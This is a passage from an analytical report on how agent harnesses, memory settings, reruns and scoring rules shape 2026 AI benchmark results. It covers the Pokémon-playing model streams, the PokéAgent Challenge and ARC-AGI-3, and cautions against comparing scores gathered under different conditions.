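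The discrepancies are even larger on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both companies ranked Claude Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol. Marie suspects the discrepancies come from differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring.

Safeguards also affected some scores. Vellum reported that Claude Fable 5 received a zero on any AutomationBench task in which its safeguards intervened. The rise from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1 may therefore partly reflect fewer interruptions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, TechSpot reported 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safety settings than Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

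Marie does not object to copying published scores when the source is clear and the conditions match. Copying can even be fairer than testing a rival in an unfamiliar harness. But a developer can tune the setup for its new model and then compare the result with older scores obtained without such tuning. On OpenAI's page, GPT-6 Astra scores about 5 points higher than Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Li and colleagues tested both models on the same benchmark and found that the gap between them changed greatly with the harness.

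## Language models playing Pokémon, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, language models under different harnesses seemed to compete on live streams of Pokémon, as they did in company launch tables. *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are nearly identical role-playing games for the Game Boy. The player explores towns, caves and mazes, trains creatures for battle, wins eight badges and finally beats the Pokémon League. A full game takes a person about a day of play and takes a language model thousands of decisions, so the harness can help or hinder the model at many points.

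### How the streams became a contest

Anthropic promoted Pokémon as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its employee David Hershey ran a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon. Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, then started Gemini Plays Pokémon. By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude, having taken about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Google employees publicised the result, although one of them, Logan Kilpatrick, noted that Claude had "a different agent harness".

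Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, argued that the two runs could not show which model was better at the game. Zhang agreed, and asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had done so much better, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion."

Even with identical harnesses, one run per model would have been weak evidence. The time Claude took to leave Mt. Moon, an early cave, varied widely between attempts. Gemini once failed a later area, the Safari Zone, because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full games, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models to test.

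### What each harness supplied

A third stream, GPT Plays Pokémon, used OpenAI's models. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares early versions of the three harnesses. Bradshaw's post, Zhang's About page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) and Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) supply many of the details.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Yes, with a coordinate grid | Yes, with a grid and detailed labels | Yes |
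| Game data as text | Location and team | Location, team, map details and positions of objects | Location, team and money |
| Tile labels | Which tiles the player can walk on | Tile types and which tiles the player can walk on | Tile colours |
| Map | None listed | Text map that fills in automatically as Gemini explores | Small map that the model builds itself |
| Path-finding | Tool that walks to a chosen tile | Another copy of Gemini that plans a route | None listed |
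| Other helper agents | Critic | Critic and boulder-puzzle solver | None listed |
| Notes and summaries | Knowledge base and summaries in files | List of goals, and a summary every 100 turns | Goal tracker and notepad |

Much of the text came from the game's memory, where the emulator stores facts such as the player's exact position. Bradshaw thought Gemini's labels and text map gave it a substantial advantage, because neither model could read the screen well.

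It is harder to say which model had better path-finding. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably did, because its tool reliably took it to any valid tile it chose. A reader objected that Claude could choose only tiles on the current screen, while Gemini's helper could plan a route halfway across an already explored map. Claude therefore still had to work out how to get around large obstacles, and could forget its plan on the way.

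The harnesses also changed over time. Karten and colleagues list a notepad and model-written tools in Gemini's harness, but in June 2025 Zhang's page still listed a notepad as a possible future addition. "The Gemini harness" could refer to quite different software depending on the month.

### Changes during a run

Zhang developed his harness in public while the first game was in progress. On April 14 he added the path-finding helper, which let Gemini solve a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. He later added the boulder-puzzle solver for Victory Road, near the end of the game. He also edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because it kept hallucinating connections.

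Zhang maintained that he had improved Gemini's general reasoning and had given only one specific hint. The hint was that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, because of a quirk that a later version of the game fixed. But Bradshaw reports that Zhang also told Gemini to stay on one floor of the hideout and solve its maze. That instruction was more specific than a general improvement, though it may not have helped, since Gemini ignored it and left.

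Zhang pointed out that Hershey had also refined Claude's harness before the stream began. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of cheating, but the runs are still not comparable, because Gemini could be given a tool made for an obstacle it had already reached, while Claude had to handle new obstacles with the tools Hershey had already chosen.

Gemini finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. A second run, in which the harness no longer changed, took 406.5 hours. The harness probably contributed to the improvement, but Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the harness's contribution cannot be determined from the two times. A later paper, *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), credits repeated human refinement of the harness when describing Gemini's completed games.

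Zhang later raced two models in the same harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, as he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. The race did not test Claude or GPT, and a harness developed around Gemini might suit them badly.

### Actions, steps and hours

The best-known figures from these runs count different things.

| Reported figure | Run | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 68,000 actions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, unfinished | The stream's action count, which missed roughly the first 48 hours |
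| About 215,000 actions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red*, unfinished | The stream's action count, including a long period without progress |
| 406.5 hours | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, completed | Real time, including the model's thinking time |
| 6,470 steps | GPT-5, *Red*, completed | Steps in the GPT harness, with no stated conversion to actions or button presses |

The April comparison, which seemed to show that Gemini had needed a third of Claude's effort, exaggerated how many actions Claude had needed to get as far as it had. Claude had reached its latest milestone at about 118,000 actions and had then been stuck for almost three weeks, during which it took nearly half of its 215,000 actions. An action could also achieve different amounts in the two harnesses, since one call to Claude's path-finding tool could move the character several tiles.

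The number of hours in a run depends heavily on how long each response took, because all three streams paused the game while the model thought. The same sequence of moves would take fewer hours on faster servers. Google reported hours to allow for differences in the time that models take per action. Hours are useful to someone waiting for an agent to finish, but they mix the quality of the decisions with the speed of the model.

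The figures are also easy to misreport. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a paper on a benchmark in which agents try to finish games quickly, reports that Gemini needed 406.5 hours "over two attempts". According to Google, the second attempt alone took 406.5 hours.

Nobody can convert GPT-5's 6,470 steps into Gemini's hours or Claude's actions without the original logs. Karten and colleagues found that the projects had no shared definitions of "steps", "actions" and "turns". Even shared definitions would not make the counts fully comparable, because models differ in how much they do in one turn. In one harness that allowed several button presses per turn, Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses, while a small Qwen model pressed only one button in 60% of its turns.

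### Do the aids play the game?

Zhang argued that the text map made up for language models' inability to form a mental map on their own, which people naturally do as they play but models could not yet do. Google similarly said it turned the screen into text because Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to use the Game Boy's pixels directly. OpenAI Five had likewise received data instead of images.

One test supports this defence. Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well. The text had evidently replaced most of what Gemini would have needed to see. The run therefore tested planning and persistence with a text description of the game, and is poor evidence that Gemini could play from the screen.

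An anonymous friend of Bradshaw tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on substantially the same harness, built from a basic version that Hershey had published. The models could barely find their way out of the first room. They usually mistook the bed or a plant for the staircase and walked to it, and they often took 50 to 70 actions to find the real staircase.

The friend added coordinates, coloured obstacles red and marked recently visited tiles. The models did better but still tried to walk through the red squares, so the aids were clearly not playing the game for them. Better vision alone would not have solved the problem, because the models also struggled with any route more complicated than a straight line. When the friend gave them data on obstacles from the game's memory, they still could not draw a reliable map. o3 once went straight to the stairs, but later took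 hundreds of actions based on a false belief about where some objects were.

Other aids went beyond perception. A second copy of the model, prompted to recognise common ways of getting stuck, helped more often than it hurt, as did telling Claude to explore a forest by "depth-first search", which means systematically trying each path and backtracking. That instruction gave Claude part of a plan it would otherwise have had to make itself. The text map in Zhang's harness is harder to classify, because it compensated for Gemini's poor vision but also recorded everywhere Gemini had been.

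A small aid can determine which model gets further. To continue, the player has to cut down a particular kind of tree, and Claude could not tell it apart from the ordinary trees around it. The friend suspected this difficulty might be the only reason Gemini was ahead. According to a viewer of the streams, Zhang's harness found these trees in the game's memory and labelled them.

In the end, the friend was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude under the same harness. The tests were informal, with few runs and frequent prompt changes, so they do not show that the models were equal. But they suggest that the large gap between the streams is weak evidence about the models.

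### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues created a standard test to replace these comparisons. In its main task for language models, an agent plays *Pokémon Emerald* from the start until it beats the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. The agent receives screenshots and limited data about its team, but nothing on puzzles, moving obstacles or items. The game keeps running while the agent thinks. The test ranks agents by milestones reached, then by time, then by number of actions. A response containing button presses counts as one action, however many presses it contains.

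The researchers describe every agent by what it observes, what tools and memory it has, how it gets feedback on its own play, and whether it was trained for the task. They then ran five models in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2's time fell between those of the Claude and Gemini models. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

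This comparison is much fairer than the one between the streams, but the shared harness still included path-finding, a store of discoveries, and helper agents for battles and puzzles. One helper could check the agent's position against map data when the agent got stuck. Measuring by time also favoured fast models. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions.

Karten and colleagues also tested the effect of the harness by running models without one and in the coding products Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Without a harness, the models completed effectively none of the task. The coding products had tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding paths, but they lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions. The specialised harness also had long-term memory, planning and helpers that checked the agent's work, but the experiment does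 not show which of these mattered most.

Extra help did not always benefit the agent. When the researchers let the agent consult Pokémon wikis, it sometimes found contradictory advice or followed instructions for another version of the game. They left the wikis out of the final harness.

The accompanying competition had 22 teams with valid entries in this task, and six finished. These three entries illustrate how much the method and the unit of measurement matter:

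| Team | Method | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatz | A language model wrote scripts, then reinforcement learning trained small networks from them | 40:13 | 1,608 |
| Anthonys | Language model with path-finding and prompts for each phase | 1:29:17 | Not listed |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with path-finding, notes and a guidebook | 2:04:29 | 649 |

Heatz won on time, but Deepest used the fewest actions of the six. Deepest took about 11.5 seconds per action and Heatz only 1.5. Both rankings are valid, but the contest's main measure was time.

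Deepest's run was also faster than the 2 hours 24 minutes that the newer Gemini 3 Flash averaged in the organisers' harness. Deepest's guidebook specified where to go and which starting creature to choose, and it supplied pictures of important buildings. Comparing a competition entry with an average gives only a rough comparison, but someone who saw only the model names and times could easily have concluded that the older model was better.

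The challenge also has a track for battles between two teams of Pokémon, where one measure is a player's expected chance of beating a random opponent. Without a harness, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and the tiny model Gemma3-1B scored 29%. A harness that searched several moves ahead raised Gemma's score to 53%. This closed more than half of the gap, but only because Gemini did not receive the same help in that comparison. Language models also lost some battles during the competition by running out of time, so the organisers later added a leaderboard with a much longer time limit.

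### Playing from screenshots alone

Claude took more than a year and several new models to finish *Pokémon Red*. *On getting unstuck* attributes the win to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and attention, and partly to tools such as one for saving screenshots for later. By the time Claude Opus 4.7 won, Hershey had added that tool and another for zooming in, but removed the critic and several hints about the images. Even on a single stream, Claude's progress therefore reflects changes in both the model and the harness.

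When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it showed the model completing *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Anthropic said that Fable 5 had used only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data, and that earlier Claude models had struggled even with additional tools. It did not publish the harness, the cost, or the number of attempts or steps.

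In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu (2026) examined nine well-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some that claimed to rely on vision inserted coordinates from the game's memory into every prompt. Hu then tried to reproduce Anthropic's run with a new harness of about 800 lines of code.

In Hu's harness, each turn works like this:

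1. The harness sends Fable 5 one enlarged screenshot and the model's own notes.
2. The model chooses a short sequence of button presses, and can also rewrite its notes.
3. The harness presses the buttons and waits for the picture to settle.
4. After 20 turns, the model summarises the recent history, and the harness deletes the old images.

Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and was still making progress when Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns. The run is good evidence that the model could play the opening of the game without the aids that earlier models had needed. It does not show that the model could finish the game, since Hu did only one run and the model won only one of the eight badges.

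Hu considered finishing the game a matter of budget, estimating that it would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. But the 2,000 turns behind that estimate advanced the game's clock by only about 19 minutes, and Hu put a human playthrough at about 25 hours. At that rate, a full game would take roughly 158,000 turns and cost $5,800, even if the harder sections did not slow progress.

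The clock also casts doubt on Hu's claim that the game ran continuously while the model was thinking. If it had, the clock should have advanced by hours, because the session lasted 6 hours 45 minutes. The prompt also described the game as moving only when Fable 5 acted. The test may therefore have been easier than Hu intended, although extra thinking time matters less in Pokémon than in StarCraft.

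More surprisingly, the model's reasoning and notes included information the game hadn't given it. On turn 78, Fable 5 wrote that it would need to collect Oak's Parcel, an item the game didn't mention until 141 turns later. It also predicted which creature its rival would choose. Hu was using a Chinese translation of the game, but the model's notes used the standard English names of towns and characters, which it must have learned in training. The prompt had told it not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon.

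Hu then ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of *Pokémon Crystal*. Fable 5 failed to cross an early route in three attempts over 763 turns. It had the general goal right but seemed to recall fewer details than it had for *FireRed*. Hu concluded that memory rather than vision explained the difference. That is plausible, but *Crystal* is older and has coarser graphics and a different map, so the games may also differ in how hard they are to see and navigate.

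Hu's harness was not completely neutral either, because its prompt contained advice based on earlier failures, such as trying a different approach after repeated mistakes and treating old notes as guesses. Hu added the rule about notes after a small model wrote that it could not move in any direction, then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu later judged that the rule for taking notes still imposed design decisions on the model, and changed it again.

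A thinner harness makes it easier to see what a model contributes, including knowledge unrelated to its ability to explore. Hu proposes testing Fable 5 on a version of Pokémon with a rearranged map that no guide describes. If the model went north expecting to find Viridian City, it would have to notice that the city was not there.

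## Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize released in March 2026, goes further than Hu's rearranged Pokémon map because its developers invented every game and keep most of them secret. The best official score rose from 0.5% in March to 100% in November. The models improved greatly in those months, but part of the rise came from harnesses that let them retain more of their own reasoning.

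### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the benchmark's technical report, describes puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

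Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it sends to developers' servers under agreements that forbid keeping the data. It reserves another 55 games for a competition.

Scores from different sets of games are not interchangeable. Under ARC Prize's own harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. In the technical report, it described the public games as easier, which fits Sol's scores, but in its *Official Testing Policy* it describes them as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

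ARC Prize also recorded how ten members of the public played each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and it kept only games that at least two people finished. When it states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

### From actions to a score

An agent earns points for completing levels in few actions. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed a level by how many actions they took, and uses the upper median as the baseline. If four or five people finished, that is the third-best result. With a baseline of h actions and an agent that took a actions, the printed formula is

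level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 30, it scores (20/30)², or 44%. It would score 25% with 40 actions and 4% with 100.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so the last level is worth a third of the score. An agent that takes 30 actions there instead of 20 earns 14.8 of a possible 33.3 points. The benchmark score is the average across games.

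An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, according to the text of the report. (The printed formula would allow 132%, because it squares the 1.15.) A game's score is capped at 100%, but the extra credit can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the game, so an agent can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level. For example, an agent that earns 115% on the last of five levels can take twice the baseline number of actions on the first and still score 100%.

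ARC-AGI-3 scoring counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent can reason or run programs for any length of time without losing points. Restarting a level counts as an action, however, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). These rules reward a harness that helps a model plan before it moves.

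To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the human median number of actions on a level. Levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on level 2 of a five-level game never reaches the last three, which are worth 80% of the score. The technical report treats the cap's effect on scores as negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn about 4% anyway, but this reasoning covers only the level where the agent is stopped. The cap could therefore substantially lower the score of an agent that learns slowly at first, or one whose harness makes it forget what it has learned.

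### ARC Prize's case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. If a developer builds a harness around particular games, or around the general format of ARC-AGI-3, the score partly measures the developer's intelligence. To show how easily this can happen, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human play, much as the Brute replayed memorised sequences on Atari.

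The official harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. A model could therefore keep notes by writing them in its reply. ARC Prize compares this setup to a person entering the testing centre without training, advice or outside tools.

The leading models did very badly under these conditions. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for the next generation, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

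ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set. Full grids quickly fill a model's context window, so a team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search its own history. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

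ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids well enough, since one of them had earned a near-perfect score on a game from the same kind of text. It also concluded that harnesses built around some games don't transfer to others and are therefore a poor way to measure progress in AI.

The second conclusion is less certain. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had targeted, so the jump to 97.1% suggests that Duke's harness transferred to at least one new game. The two results show that the same harness can greatly improve a model's play in one game without helping in another. They also fit OpenAI's later explanation for the low scores, because Duke's harness largely served to help the model remember.

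### Two settings and a threefold gain

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low on small puzzle games. The model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a vision-only harness and completed a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. In July they examined Sol's attempts, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low scores to how the official harness handled memory.

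Models like Sol reason privately before they reply. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had made, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for one level of the game vc33. A model could therefore lose the beginning of a level before it reached the end.

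OpenAI ran the public games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, and turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history from one action to the next, and compaction replaced the deletion of old messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

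This is strong evidence that the official harness lowered Sol's score, because the model and the games were the same in both tests. It doesn't show how much each setting contributed, since OpenAI reported a score only for the two together. It also covers only one company's model. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so their scores may fall more than those of other models when a harness removes it. Even with both settings, Sol scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimated at 48% from the official game logs.

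Many later reports gave Sol's original score as 7.8%, which is the semi-private result. Comparing that with 38.3% gives a nearly fivefold gain, but the gain on the same games was just under threefold.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but considered general API settings fair if every customer can use them. Neither retained reasoning nor compaction was specific to ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI's experiment doesn't provide enough evidence for the headline's claim that Sol beats Claude Opus 5. That would require testing both models on the same games with comparable memory.

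### Custom harnesses near 100%

A harness built to solve ARC-AGI-3 doesn't belong on the official leaderboard by Chollet's standard. Several teams built such harnesses and scored close to 100%.

The best documented is Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes the model treat each game as a scientific problem:

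1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change them.
3. It checks the program's predictions against the recorded history and corrects any errors.
4. It plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game.

A plan that fails inside the program costs no actions, so Schema takes full advantage of the scoring rules.

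The Schema harness scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues measured both scores themselves on the 25 public games, and ARC Prize did not check them. *Schema* (2026) reports that these games contain 183 levels.

The researchers also reran games with low scores. They ran Opus 4.8 first, then used Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rerun used a higher reasoning effort. This has the same effect as reporting the best of several training runs. Suppose an agent is equally likely to score 60 or 100 each time it plays a game, so its average is 80. If researchers rerun every game that scores 60 and keep the higher score, the average rises to 90, although the agent hasn't improved.

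The rerun rule also means that the 98.98% score combines the results of two models. The rule probably doesn't account for most of Schema's advantage, because Sol scored only 13.3% on the same games under the official harness. But we can't tell from the final score how well Opus 4.8 would have done in one attempt.

Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to completing every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article covers this in one sentence and omits which games Nvidia used, how many attempts it made and who checked the result. An agent that completes every level can still score well below 100%, because taking too many actions can lose it most of the credit for a level.

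The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, report a score of 99.95%. Their harness writes every move to a log file outside the model's context window, and the model retrieves the parts it needs. In the research behind this design, Schema and another specialised harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens to reach similar scores. This suggests that an agent can do well without a very expensive harness if it can look up its earlier moves.

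Memory files also helped a much cheaper agent in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran offline for nine hours on one graphics card, using a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next inside Codex's software. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which survived when the context window filled up.

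GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's minimal harness. The two scores probably come from different games, and few people would take them as evidence that the compressed model is better. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many choices, including the memory files, faster software and, in one submitted version, extra training.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

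When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results under two conditions. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that a model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer supplies, which for OpenAI meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran the 55 semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

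| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, as The Next Web noted. That is 34 points higher than its best score under the Standard harness.

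Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning after every action has to reconstruct the game each time, and more effort helps it do so. If it keeps its reasoning, it has less to work out. In its July experiment, OpenAI found that Sol thought for less time before each action when it could read its earlier thoughts.

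The Provider Adapter also cost less, even though it kept more information. In the cases GPT-6 Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. Higher effort similarly reduced the cost under the Standard harness, because the model needed fewer actions to finish.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Schema had made earlier models do something similar, but GPT-6 Astra did it without instructions. The technical report had predicted this kind of change, citing step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders applied to language models and later became part of how developers trained them. An aid that causes a gap between two models this year may make little difference to their successors.

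### Why 99.9% against 7.8% misled

The comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread after the launch. The Next Web (2026), for instance, presented them as the scores of the new model and its predecessor. Both were semi-private scores, but Sol had run under the Standard harness and GPT-6 Astra under the Provider Adapter. The Next Web later acknowledged that its coverage had omitted the difference in harnesses.

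OpenAI's scorecard listed 7.8% for Sol, but a Hacker News commenter, intenex, quoted a note from the scorecard estimating that Sol would score about 30% with the Responses API harness. The commenter suspected that OpenAI didn't use the higher figure because it would then have had to adjust Claude Opus 5's score too.

With that estimate, we can fill in the grid of models and harnesses.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
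|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) | About 22 points |
| Difference | 55 points | About 70 points | About 15 points |

The models differ by 55 points under the Standard harness and by about 70 under the Provider Adapter. The harness therefore accounts for roughly 22 to 37 points of the published 92-point gap, or between a quarter and two fifths of it.

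The Next Web's headline overcorrected by crediting the harness and not the model. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, Sol would still have trailed GPT-6 Astra by some 70 points with the same harness. Astra was a much better player than Sol under either condition, though the misleading comparison exaggerated its lead.

A smaller problem was that OpenAI reported the highest score at any effort level, as it did in the rest of its launch table. The 99.9% came from high effort, not max. The draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the max-effort run, so the choice made little difference.

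### Should a test preserve the model's reasoning?

OpenAI's best argument is that people remember their reasoning between moves. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give AI systems and people the same procedure, with no extra information or advice for either. Someone at the testing centre who worked out on the third move that the blue square was a door would still remember it on the fourth, but a model under the Standard harness would have that conclusion available only if it had written it down. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning gives it no extra information about the game.

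OpenAI can also point out that its customers normally use these settings. A test without them may compare models fairly but still badly underestimate what the public can do with a model. The difference for GPT-6 Astra was large enough to affect judgments of how quickly AI is improving.

ARC Prize can reply that the Standard harness lets a model remember things by writing them down, and that deciding what to write down is part of learning an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness and Sol scored 7.8%, so the harness did not stop a better model from learning. The Standard harness is also the same for every developer, while each developer can design its own memory features for the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize can't inspect the reasoning those features preserve, because the developer's system returns it in a form outsiders can't read.

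These arguments support different tests. The Standard harness is a fixed harness, suited to comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to a native harness, although it doesn't include tools such as Codex's command line. A comparison between two companies' adapters is partly a comparison of their memory systems.

ARC Prize decided to report the conditions separately and label each result. This is better than choosing one, because readers can see how much a model depends on its developer's memory features. It also removes the temptation to treat the higher number as the model's true score. But the labels only help if people include them when quoting the scores, and people began quoting the 99.9% without its label almost immediately.

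### One run and a $10,000 cap

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once and to cap each semi-private run at $10,000. In September, its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000.

The GPT-6 Astra runs in the table above exceeded this cap, costing between $17,332 and $48,090 each. The policy mentions the GPT-6 Astra results, so ARC Prize had updated it since the launch, but it lists no exception to the cap for them. The technical report had already put the cost of testing leading models at tens of thousands of dollars.

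Enforcing the $10,000 cap would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's scores under both harnesses, because ARC Prize marks games as incorrect if a model doesn't produce a full set of answers, according to the leaderboard's notes. The scores would probably have fallen more under the Standard harness, where each run cost more. If ARC Prize enforces the cap for some models and waives it for others, the models differ in budget as well as ability. ARC Prize could fix this by publishing the limit it actually applied to each run.

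The single-run rule is easier to defend, since five runs of GPT-6 Astra at medium effort under the Standard harness would have cost about $240,000. But a single run doesn't show how much a score would vary by chance. Under the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher at high effort than at max, which could easily be luck. The harnesses differed by at least 36 points at every effort level in the table, so that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

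### Scores at the end of 2026

By November, several models had reached the top of the scale. These are the four highest scores that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for October and November 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

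TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed GPT-6.2 Astra's score, the first perfect one on ARC-AGI-3. It also reports that the model did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding agents, and that some users complained of repeated steps and odd questions during long tasks.

The order of the top four models means little. Each of the 55 games is worth about 1.8 points, so GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by half a game and Claude Fable 5.2 by slightly more than one. Each model was run only once, and a second run could change any of these places. The scores are too close to 100% for a better harness to raise them much.

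The list has columns for the date, developer, model and benchmark, but none for the harness. To find out whether two scores came from the same condition, a reader has to check each model's results page.

This matters more for the lower-scoring models. In the same weeks, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. No model it added between October 7 and November 20 scored between 6% and 97%. A low score under the Standard harness is weak evidence of what a model could do with its reasoning intact, because GPT-5.6 Sol also scored below 10% on the semi-private games before OpenAI showed how much its memory settings mattered. The smaller models may still be much worse at learning new games.

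## Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately, 2026

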